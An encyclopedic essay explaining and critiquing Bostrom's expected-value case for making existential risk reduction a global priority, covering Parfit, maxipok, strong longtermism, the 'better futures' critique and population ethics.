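# Existential risk reduction as a global priority: the expected-value argument and its influence on policy

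## What existential risk and expected value mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the future could hold so much value that even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing it outweighs almost any other good people could do. Philosophers have disputed the argument since then, donors have spent money because of it, and Bostrom's terms have appeared in official documents.

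The argument combines a category of disaster, existential risk, with a way of calculating under uncertainty, expected value. Both are easy to misread because "existential", "expected" and "probability" have looser meanings in everyday speech.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. He uses that phrase because his concern is not with *Homo sapiens* as a biological species. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that need not be a loss, and he thinks permanently preventing such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe. "Premature" means before technological maturity, his term for a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest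 feasible. He counts a civilisation as successful if it reaches that level, makes good use of it and dies out when the universe runs down.

He divides existential catastrophes into four classes, according to how humanity falls short:

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before technological maturity. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, the paper that introduced the concept, imagined a "doomsday virus" that someone engineers to combine a long latency with high mortality.
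- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A stable world regime might block all further technological change, and use surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that wastes most of what it could have achieved and that nobody can later put right. Machines might replace biological minds and turn out to have no consciousness, which would leave a rich and capable civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy the riches.
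- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them for ever, for instance to hostile aliens. Bostrom includes this class for completeness. He thinks people today can do nothing about it beyond getting humanity to maturity in good order.

How much of this a reader accepts depends on their values. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace Bostrom's perspective to two commitments. The first is total utilitarianism, which holds that an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding good lives improves it. The second is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Beard and Torres note that few people share either commitment.

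By Bostrom's definition, a healthy, peaceful society that stopped at about today's level of technology and lasted until the ageing sun made the Earth uninhabitable would be an existential catastrophe. His reason is that mature technology could have supported astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, which will persuade only those who think that missing out on such lives is a loss. He also concedes that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, since one might forestall something worse. The case for preventing extinction depends much less on counting those missed lives as a loss, and a reader can reject most of the transhumanist picture and still accept it.

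### A war that civilisation survives

Existential risk is often confused with extinction risk and global catastrophic risk. Extinction risk is narrower, because existential risk also includes collapse without recovery and some more esoteric dystopias, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject. Global catastrophic risk is defined by the scale of the harm, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage in a book they edited in 2008, according to a review by Baum (2009). Other writers and some legislators have set different thresholds.

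Suppose a nuclear war kills most people, and the survivors farm for some centuries before their descendants rebuild an industrial civilisation and continue to develop. The death toll is hundreds of times the 10-million threshold for a global catastrophe. But humanity avoids extinction and still fulfils its potential, though later, so the war is not an existential catastrophe. Even a delay of several million years is brief on the timescales Bostrom considers.

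Many people find this verdict repellent. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and putting planetary violence in a lesser category. Bostrom had partly anticipated this criticism in 2002. He called global disasters that humanity can recover from "endurable", including a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, but added that endurable did not mean acceptable or minor. That seems a fair answer about the wording, but a weaker one about priorities, because the purpose of separating existential risks from other risks is to put them first when money and effort are short.

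If the survivors in the story never rebuilt, the war would be an existential catastrophe of the stagnation kind, even if people lived on for a very long time. Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually recover from a collapse, and he asks anyone who disagrees to give a reason. In 2002 he had offered one himself, which is that we may already have used up the easily mined coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society would need to rebuild.

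On the day after the war, nobody could know which of the two stories they were in. This uncertainty is why a nuclear war can pose an existential risk even if most such wars would not turn out to be existential catastrophes. It also explains the appeal of a rival definition that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed in 2015. According to Beard and Torres, they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. A war that left the survivors a one-in-ten chance of rebuilding would then presumably qualify at once, even if they later rebuilt. Under Bostrom's definition, nobody could tell whether the war qualified until the outcome was known.

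### Expected value

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose a coastal town can afford only one of two projects, a clinic or a sea wall. The clinic is certain to save 100 lives. The sea wall will save lives only if there is a great flood, and the town's engineers estimate a 1% chance of one during the wall's life. Such a flood would kill 50,000 people without the wall and nobody with it.

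- Clinic: 1 × 100 = 100 lives.
- Sea wall: (0.01 × 50,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 500 lives.

By expected value the town should build the wall, although in 99 cases out of 100 the wall will never save anyone.

Few real measures abolish a risk outright, so what usually matters is the change in probability. Say a cheaper wall would only cut the chance of a deadly flood from 1% to 0.8%. That is a fall of 0.2 percentage points, and 0.002 × 50,000 gives 100 lives, level with the clinic. (In relative terms the same fall is 20%, which sounds a good deal more impressive. It pays to check which of the two a writer means.)

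Bostrom's argument has this form, with the whole future of humanity in place of the 50,000. If the change in probability is a thousand times smaller and the stakes are a thousand times larger, the expected value is the same. The arithmetic sets no limit on the stakes, so if they are large enough, a change in probability far too small for anyone to notice will outweigh any ordinary good.

Calculating expected value is just multiplication. That people *ought* to pick the option with the highest expected value is a further claim, which Beard and Torres describe as the most influential theory of how to decide when outcomes are uncertain. An insurer with a million policies has good reason to follow this rule, because its results will come out close to the average. Humanity can go extinct only once, so applying the rule to extinction requires a reason other than the long run.

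### Probability without a track record

The town's engineers can look up past floods, but no such record of human extinctions can exist, because nobody would be left to keep it. The expected-value argument therefore requires "probability" to mean something other than an observed frequency.

Bostrom uses "probability" to mean, roughly, the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the evidence now available. For example, he counts an empty cave as unsafe, in the sense that matters to your decision, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

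The first atomic test, in 1945, illustrates the same point. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule out the disaster based on what they knew. The risk later vanished because the evidence changed, even though the atmosphere had not.

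This way of thinking keeps people from assuming they are safe because they know little about a risk. Beard and Torres describe a Bayesian account of probability, in which a person can assign a probability to any outcome, however little she knows about it, and should revise it as evidence comes in. She should never set it at zero, because then no amount of evidence could change her mind.

The figure may still be a poor one. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Beard and Torres, who work on these risks themselves, judge that number to be "of little scientific or academic value". Bostrom's standard is what a *reasonable* observer would believe, so a strongly held estimate may still fail it. For unprecedented events, it is hard to show that any particular number meets that standard.

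### Parfit's three outcomes

The thought that drives the argument is older than the term "existential risk". The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning*, the closing section of his book *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

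Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is clearly worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two steps between them is larger. He believed that most people would choose the step from peace to the war that kills 99%, which is 99 times larger if we count only deaths. Parfit thought that the step from 99% to 100% was very much greater.

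His reason was the length of time at stake. The Earth, he wrote, will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were compressed into a single day, the roughly 5,000 years so far would take up about 0.4 seconds. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people, and their descendants, could still live out the rest of that history, but if the last 1% died too, all of it would be lost.

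Besides the number of happy lives, Parfit mentioned a second reason for his ranking, which he took from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. The sciences, the arts and moral progress may well reach their highest achievements in later centuries. A reader who dislikes adding up wellbeing across billions of years can therefore still accept Parfit's ranking.

The comparison depends on two assumptions. The first is that the survivors would recover. If the remaining 1% would only dwindle, the 99% war is nearly as bad as the total one, and the greater difference is again between peace and war. The second is that it matters whether future people come to exist. On the view that an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for someone, people who never live lose nothing, and the total war is worse than the 99% war by little more than the deaths of the remaining 1%. Parfit never accepted this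 view. Parfit (2017) called such principles "deeply mistaken" and held that, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years, it would probably be very much worse if we had none.

### From Parfit to 2013

Sidgwick had already described human extinction as the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who was campaigning against nuclear weapons when Parfit's book came out, calculated that about 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth.

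Bostrom's 2002 paper named the subject and defined its scope. Earlier authors had mostly studied one threat at a time, or extinction alone, but he grouped together everything that could permanently wreck humanity's prospects. At the time, he called his four classes of risk bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A year later, *Astronomical Waste* extended Sagan's kind of calculation beyond Earth. As Beard and Torres summarise it, Bostrom estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ biological humans per century, and vastly more minds if they ran on computers.

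The idea then began to reach people who assess risks professionally. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner published a book on catastrophes, which Bostrom later listed among works that looked broadly at global catastrophic risks, not only existential ones. Matheny (2007) argued in *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, that the chance of extinction this century may be very low but the expected value of preventing it is still high, because it reflects the value of all future human lives. He then estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid strike large enough to cause human extinction, an approach closer to budget analysis than anything in Parfit.

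By 2013, most parts of the argument already existed. Bostrom combined them, added a calculation, and published the result in the journal *Global Policy* under a title that presented preventing existential risk as a global priority. The argument holds only if future lives count, the future will be long and good, people can reduce the risk, and tiny probabilities deserve full weight. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions. Whether the argument influenced governments is a separate, historical question, since even a sound argument may have had no effect. Official action on catastrophic risks does not settle that question, because a government can want to stop an asteroid purely to protect its living citizens. NASA already had a programme for tracking near-Earth asteroids when Bostrom wrote his first paper on existential risk.

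## Bostrom's 2013 calculation and the maxipok rule

Bostrom did not number his premises in 2013, but his argument needs four of them:

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, its future could hold a vast amount of value.
2. Future lives count as much as present ones, and the value of lives adds up.
3. People alive today can lower the risk of existential catastrophe.
4. Under uncertainty, people should choose the option with the highest expected value.

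Bostrom concludes that people who act from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole" should put reducing existential risk ahead of other aims. The word "impersonal" narrows the claim considerably, so that it applies to a donor who wants her money to do the most good for anyone, anywhere, but not to a father saving for his daughter's education.

Bostrom supports the four premises unevenly. Most of the arithmetic goes into showing that the future could be vast. To work through the simplest case, he assumes that future lives count equally and add up, so two similar lives are worth twice one, and it makes no difference when someone lives or whether she already exists. Philosophers dispute this, and Bostrom says he will not try to settle it. In a footnote he concedes that theories which add up value face unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. He gives the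 least support for the premise that people can lower the risk, and says that the problem of how to minimise it "has no known solution". His calculations therefore use hypothetical cuts in risk, and estimate what such a cut would be worth if somebody could make it.

### A billion people for a billion years

Bostrom starts with Earth alone. He uses Parfit's figure of a billion habitable years and supposes that the planet can sustain at least a billion people at a time, far fewer than live on it now.

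- A billion people × a billion years = 10¹⁸ years of life.
- At roughly 100 years per life, that makes 10¹⁶ lives.
- One millionth of one percentage point is 0.000001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸.
- 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

A cut of that size would take a risk of 20% down to 19.999999%.

Bostrom first says that the *potential* exists for 10¹⁶ lives, then treats 10¹⁶ as a minimum for the *expected* loss from a catastrophe. On the Earth-only picture, the two match only if humanity, having escaped the catastrophe, is certain to last the full billion years. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting that long, and otherwise died out early, the same cut in risk would be worth about 100,000 lives. Bostrom would presumably answer that the Earth-only figure is still too low because it leaves out so much. That answer depends on his larger estimates and on later dangers not repeatedly cutting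 the future short.

### The reachable universe

The larger estimates count all the descendants we could ever have, on any planet. For biological humans, Bostrom gets at least 10³⁴ years of life. He estimates the number of stars from the matter we could reach in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, then assumes one habitable planet for every thousand stars, each able to support a billion people for a billion years. This is the same assumption he makes for Earth, so the total is equivalent to about 10¹⁶ Earths. He grants that several of these inputs are debatable, but says that changing them by a few orders of magnitude would still leave an astronomical number.

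His other estimate, 10⁵⁴ years of life, is for minds that run on computers. The futurist Robert Bradbury had estimated that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, a star could power 10²⁵ minds at once. Bostrom assumes that the average star lasts 5 billion years. He also mistakenly converts the total into 10⁷¹ operations, when 10⁵⁴ years at 10¹⁷ operations a second comes to more than 10⁷⁸. His argument depends only on the number of years, which follows from his inputs. To accept this estimate, a reader has to believe that a simulated brain would have experiences and that they would matter as much as ours.

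| Future | Years of life | Lives of 100 years | Worth of cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ lives |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² | 10²⁴ lives |
| Simulated minds | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ lives |

Bostrom does not take the bottom row at face value. He gives it a mere 1% chance of being correct, and then shrinks the cut in risk to one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. Even that, he writes, is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give more:

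10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom therefore understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't weaken his conclusion, since the correct figure is larger, but it is a sign of how little the exact numbers matter. To refute the argument, a critic has to challenge one of its premises rather than the estimate of habitable planets.

The strength of Bostrom's conclusion depends on the size of the future. He suggests that even the tiniest cut in existential risk has a higher expected value than any "ordinary" good, such as saving a billion lives for certain. If the future is confined to Earth, matching a billion lives would take a cut of a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Many smaller cuts are conceivable, so the claim about the tiniest cut depends on humanity settling space or simulating minds.

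Bostrom also concludes that if someone saved a billion lives, the effect on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly outweigh the direct benefit. Whether the rescue was good overall would then depend mainly on a side effect that nobody knows how to measure.

### Maxipok

Bostrom sums up this argument in a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

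The name resembles maximin, the well-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, but the two rules give very different advice. We can never reduce existential risk to zero. Bostrom's example is a change in the vacuum of space that might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. The worst case for any action is therefore that humanity is about to end, and under maximin we should choose whatever would be best on that assumption. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying. Maxipok takes account of how *likely* the end is, so it gives us a reason to reduce the risk even though we cannot eliminate it.

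Bostrom calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and says there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He intends the rule to help people set priorities. People have limited altruism, and if one kind of work does many orders of magnitude more good than the rest, they would do well to concentrate on it. He also warns that governments could use speculative risks to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or the loss of civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts to prevent disaster could increase existential risk overall.

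These limits are sensible, but the calculation does not imply them. If cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point outweighs a billion lives, no other moral end could ever outweigh reducing that risk. Anyone who thinks some acts are wrong even when they reduce existential risk needs a reason that does not depend on adding up value.

### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had already used similar figures to ask whether humanity should hurry to colonise space. He estimated that our local supercluster contains 10¹³ stars. If it were colonised by simulated minds, each century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. This seems to imply that a utilitarian should advance technology as fast as possible.

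Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delays in colonizing space, because the time available is so long. If the resources of the supercluster last a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of the total. Raising the probability that we get there at all by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, as much as a 10-million-year delay would lose. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that a one-point gain would justify a delay of over 10 million years, whereas the delays we could realistically cause are years or decades. He concludes that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

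The exchange rate applies only to temporary delays. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, so maxipok does not support halting technology permanently. In 2013 he compared humanity to a rocket in midair. The rocket could save fuel by hovering, which would look more sustainable for a while, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

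The ranking also depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. For her, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. But she would also want those people to live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, which might greatly extend their lives. Faster technological progress therefore matters to her, and she has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction.

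### Strong longtermism

Later writers tied the case for reducing existential risk to particular dangers and projects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves restates Bostrom's reasoning and cites Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), among others, for the claim that new technologies in particular pose significant existential risks.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes the broader claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. Reducing existential risk is one way to affect the far future, but there may be others.

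They also handle probability more carefully than Bostrom did. According to Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, they assume a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives per century. That gives an expected 10¹⁴ future lives. They then argue that any reasonable estimate must allow some chance of settling space or creating digital minds, which raises the expected number to at least 10²⁴.

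The paper applies these numbers to real projects. Spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across would cut the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by an estimated 1 in 300 billion. Spending $250 billion on healthcare systems to guard against pandemics would cut it by about 1 in 2.2 million. The best charities working on present problems save about 0.025 lives per $100. The last column of the table below shows the same calculation for the Earth-only figure.

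| Project | Lives per $100 if 10²⁴ are at stake | Lives per $100 if 10¹⁴ are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | about 300,000 | about 0.00003 |
| Guarding against pandemics | about 200 million | about 0.02 |

With 10²⁴ lives at stake, both projects far outperform the best present-day charities. With 10¹⁴, pandemic prevention does slightly worse than those charities, and the asteroid search does nearly a thousand times worse than them. So for these two projects, the case for putting the far future first depends on some chance of space settlement or digital minds. Bostrom's paper could not show this because it considered hypothetical reductions in risk without giving their costs.

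Greaves and MacAskill also distinguish *axiological* strong longtermism, the claim that far-future effects matter most to how good our actions are, from *deontic* strong longtermism, the claim that they matter most to what we should do. A person can accept the first and reject the second, because an action with the better result can still be wrong. For example, nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to kill one patient to save five with his organs, though doing so might have the better result.

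Greaves and MacAskill propose a principle about high stakes to get from one claim to the other. When some actions have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice and break no serious moral constraint, we should do one of them. Giving money to prevent pandemics seems to meet these conditions. The resulting conclusion is more modest than "maximise expected value" because it allows for moral constraints and limits on sacrifice.

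But some moral theories do not let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. Karri Heikkinen traces a problem for Greaves and MacAskill to this principle, and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against such theories than to accommodate them. In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad (2021) suggests that the best option for the long term may be the best choice overall in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose.

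### Are surviving futures roughly alike?

Maxipok does not distinguish between a splendid future and a mediocre one, because both avoid existential catastrophe. This doesn't matter if futures without such a catastrophe are roughly equal in value, or if nobody today can affect which of them we get. MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have argued since 2025 that neither condition holds.

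*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) separates Surviving from Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a future of roughly zero value. Flourishing is how good the future is if we do avoid one, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill uses 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing as illustrations, and says these are close to his own views.

- Making survival certain would add 20 percentage points of probability of a future worth 10%. The gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the best feasible future.
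- Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise its value from 10% to 100%, with an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy it. The gain is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

If the chance of survival is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, raising Flourishing to 100% would do 36 times as much good as eliminating the risk of not surviving. Raising it to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating that risk. The ratio rises to 361 if survival is 95% and Flourishing is 5%, and to 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%. But if survival is 50% and Flourishing is 90%, securing survival would do nine times as much good as raising Flourishing to 100%.

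The ratio therefore depends heavily on the 10% figure. MacAskill thinks the gap between today's world and what most of us would call utopia may be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that great futures are a narrow target that even an abundant civilisation could miss. Someone who thinks a happy, free and peaceful world would already contain most of the value worth having will put Flourishing far higher, which will shrink the ratio.

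The numbers also measure only the size of the two problems, not how much progress a given effort would make on either. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that work on Flourishing is "in the same ballpark" of priority as work on Surviving. MacAskill and Trammell (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The basic case for better futures*. They treat expected value as the product of the two quantities, and point out in their supplement that the action that most increases one factor is very unlikely to be the one that most increases the product.

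MacAskill and Guive Assadi then attacked maxipok directly in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In their thought experiment, terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

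They divide the effect of any action into two parts. *Existential impact* is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of a surviving future as things stand. *Trajectory impact* is the change in the value of a surviving future, multiplied by the new probability of survival. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, the government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, a net loss. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

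Maxipok might fare better in real cases. Bostrom warned in 2013 that a world government with enough surveillance to stop such attacks would create its own risk of permanent tyranny. If it raised that risk by more than one percentage point, maxipok would reject it too. The example depends on MacAskill and Assadi's assumption that the damage is certain and moderate, at 5%, and how often we face such choices is an open question.

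Bostrom recognized part of the problem in a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which MacAskill and Assadi quote. He said the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for a strict version of this division, in which futures cluster near zero value or near some high value and nothing we do can move them in between. They consider three reasons to believe it.

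- *Good societies converge.* Bostrom mentioned the thought that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi answer with an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally best and not care, or take care never to find out.
- *Value has a ceiling.* If a merely good world is already close to the maximum, nearly every surviving future will be about as good as any other. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this fits common sense: they would not swap a guaranteed happy world for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. But they think that badness has no matching floor. With about 10²² star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance that someone fills them with suffering could make survival bad in expectation. A ceiling would also weaken Bostrom's own calculation, which needs the value of lives to keep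 adding up.
- *The best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest.* A future would then be worth a great deal if it aimed at exactly the right thing and next to nothing otherwise. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. But different groups might control different parts of space, and if half of them aimed at the right thing, the future would have about half the possible value.

Smaller changes might still fade over time, so that only catastrophes have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in this century, when some set of values or institutions becomes effectively permanent, is at least as likely as extinction. One route is artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the general abilities of a person), which could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against stored originals. Another is the first division of space,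 if star systems are easy to defend. Both routes are speculative, but no more so than the space settlement on which Bostrom's larger numbers depend.

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the most careful reply, in the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He says that maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes no sense to call it false, and that it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. He also thinks a weaker form of Dichotomy could be enough to guide many decisions. He suspects that most of the lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good, which would make them existential catastrophes. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions as well as a proof that they exist.

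This seems right about the rule of thumb, but it does not justify the stronger claim that people who care about the long term should work on nothing else. Cotton-Barratt says he has argued against that claim himself.

Another commenter used the argument about dividing up space to defend maxipok. If the universe ends up split among a vast number of groups, their differences will average out, so surviving futures will have similar total value and the priority is to survive until the division. Maxipok would then do well even if the average were mediocre, because the rule depends on surviving futures being similar in value, not on their being excellent. MacAskill and Assadi think we could still shift the average by slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values when settlement begins.

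Others doubt that pursuing survival and pursuing flourishing differ in practice. A commenter on *Should We Aim for Flourishing Over Mere Survival* expects that if we solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, we will probably get a near-optimal future, and that otherwise we all die. The dictator is also a problem for this view, because an AI that faithfully serves someone who does not care about the good will not produce much of it. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls the idea that we can leave flourishing for later generally overstated. Lock-in is the obvious reason to think so, because later generations cannot improve what an earlier one has made permanent.

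Maxipok's biggest advantage may be political. As a reader of *Against Maxipok* observed, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world. They would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for choosing them.

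## Whether future people's lives count, and for how much

Bostrom's premise about future lives combines two claims: that a life in the year 3000 matters as much as a similar life today, and that adding another good life makes the world better. Many people accept only the first claim. They care what happens to whoever is alive in the year 3000, but see nothing wrong with no one being alive then.

The total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, includes both claims. According to *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, this view makes reducing existential risk one of the main moral issues facing humanity. Bostrom's calculation works only if extra lives keep adding value at about the same rate however many there already are, so it needs the total view or something close to it.

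### The repugnant conclusion

Score each life by its wellbeing, so that 100 is a superb life, 1 is a life barely worth living, and 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Then compare two worlds:

- World A: 10 billion people × 100 = 1 trillion.
- World Z: 2 trillion people × 1 = 2 trillion.

On the total view, Z is twice as good as A. However high the scores in A are, Z will have a higher total if its population is large enough. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* illustrates the lives in Z with his example of people whose only pleasures are potatoes and Muzak.

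Bostrom's argument does not rely on such lives, since he thinks future lives could be considerably better than ours. But anyone who adds up welfare as he does has to accept that 10¹⁶ people at welfare level 1 are worth as much as 10¹⁴ people at level 100.

*Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, lists several of the many ways philosophers have tried to avoid the conclusion, including giving each extra person less value than the last, and denying that any number of poor lives can add up to one excellent life. The entry notes that these theories also have counterintuitive results. If we rank worlds by average wellbeing, for example, a world of people in agony gets better when we add people in slightly milder agony. Some of these theories would also weaken Bostrom's argument. If extra lives add less and less value, up to a ceiling, 10⁵² lives may be worth hardly more than 10¹⁶.

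There is also a direct argument for the conclusion. Start with a million people at level 100, and suppose there are two alternatives:

- The same million people rise to 101, and a billion extra people exist at level 1.
- All 1.001 billion people live at level 3.

The first alternative looks better than the starting point, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. The second looks better than the first, because it has more wellbeing and shares it equally. If "better than" is transitive, the outcome with the crowd at level 3 is better than the one with a million people at level 100. The forum post *Repugnance and replacement* points out that some person-affecting views, which are supposed to avoid this result, still lead to it in a three-way choice like this one.

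In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists, including Greaves, MacAskill and Ord, agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion. Some of them think our intuitions fail with very large numbers, or that we picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Others note that the conclusion assumes populations of unlimited size, which may never be possible in practice. Bostrom cannot easily use this last defence, because his argument relies on taking populations of 10³² or 10⁵² seriously when setting priorities.

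The repugnant conclusion therefore counts against the total view without refuting it. Zuber and colleagues report that Parfit himself came to think he had been mistaken to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions seemed implausible.

### People who will exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Thornley observes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that such views typically never require us to create extra people or make them more likely to exist. On Bostrom's account, the main effect of preventing extinction is to make extra people more likely to exist.

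If future people's lives don't count, only the harm to people alive now remains. There are about 8 billion of them, so cutting the risk of sudden extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 80 lives in expectation, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation. A cut of a whole percentage point would still save 80 million, which is ample reason to prevent a war or a plague that would kill everyone.

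The two views disagree more sharply about a virus that sterilises the whole population but does no other physical harm. On the total view, this would be nearly as bad as killing everybody, since the same future would be lost. On a person-affecting view, it is bad because of what the living would go through, such as unwanted childlessness and an old age with nobody young to run the hospitals. The distant future could have some weight on this view too, but only if life-extending technology arrives in time for people alive today.

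Most people also think it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but agony, but not wrong to decide against having a happy one. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the asymmetry. A person-affecting view easily explains the second judgment, because a happy child who never exists loses nothing. The first is harder to explain, because if the miserable child had never existed, there would have been no one to be better off. Defenders of the view usually reply that a person in agony has a complaint against whoever created her, whereas not creating a happy person leaves no one with a complaint.

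Suppose 10¹⁶ people will live in the future, and one in a thousand will have a life not worth living. Under the asymmetry, those 10¹³ lives count against the future and the happy lives count for nothing, so universal sterility would be an improvement, apart from its effects on the living. One way to avoid this result is to let happy lives cancel out miserable ones without otherwise counting in favour. A mostly happy future is then neither better nor worse than an empty one, and the case for preventing extinction again rests on the interests of people already alive.

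The best-known objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. *The Repugnant Conclusion*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses two women who could each have a healthier child, one by taking a treatment while pregnant and the other by postponing her pregnancy. If the second woman waits, she will conceive a different child. If she does not wait, waiting would not have been better for the child she has, because he would not have existed. Parfit thought this made no moral difference, and that the second woman ought to wait just as the first ought to take the treatment.

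Like the second woman's choice, major policies affect which people will exist. They change who meets whom and when couples conceive, so after a few centuries hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different policy. Someone who counts only people who will exist anyway must therefore conclude that ruining the climate of 2400 harms almost nobody living then.

The non-identity problem is a serious objection to the strict view, but it doesn't establish the total view. Someone can think that *if* there are going to be people, we should make sure they are well off, without thinking that more people would be an improvement. The problem gives us a reason to care how good the future is, but it doesn't settle whether there should be a future at all.

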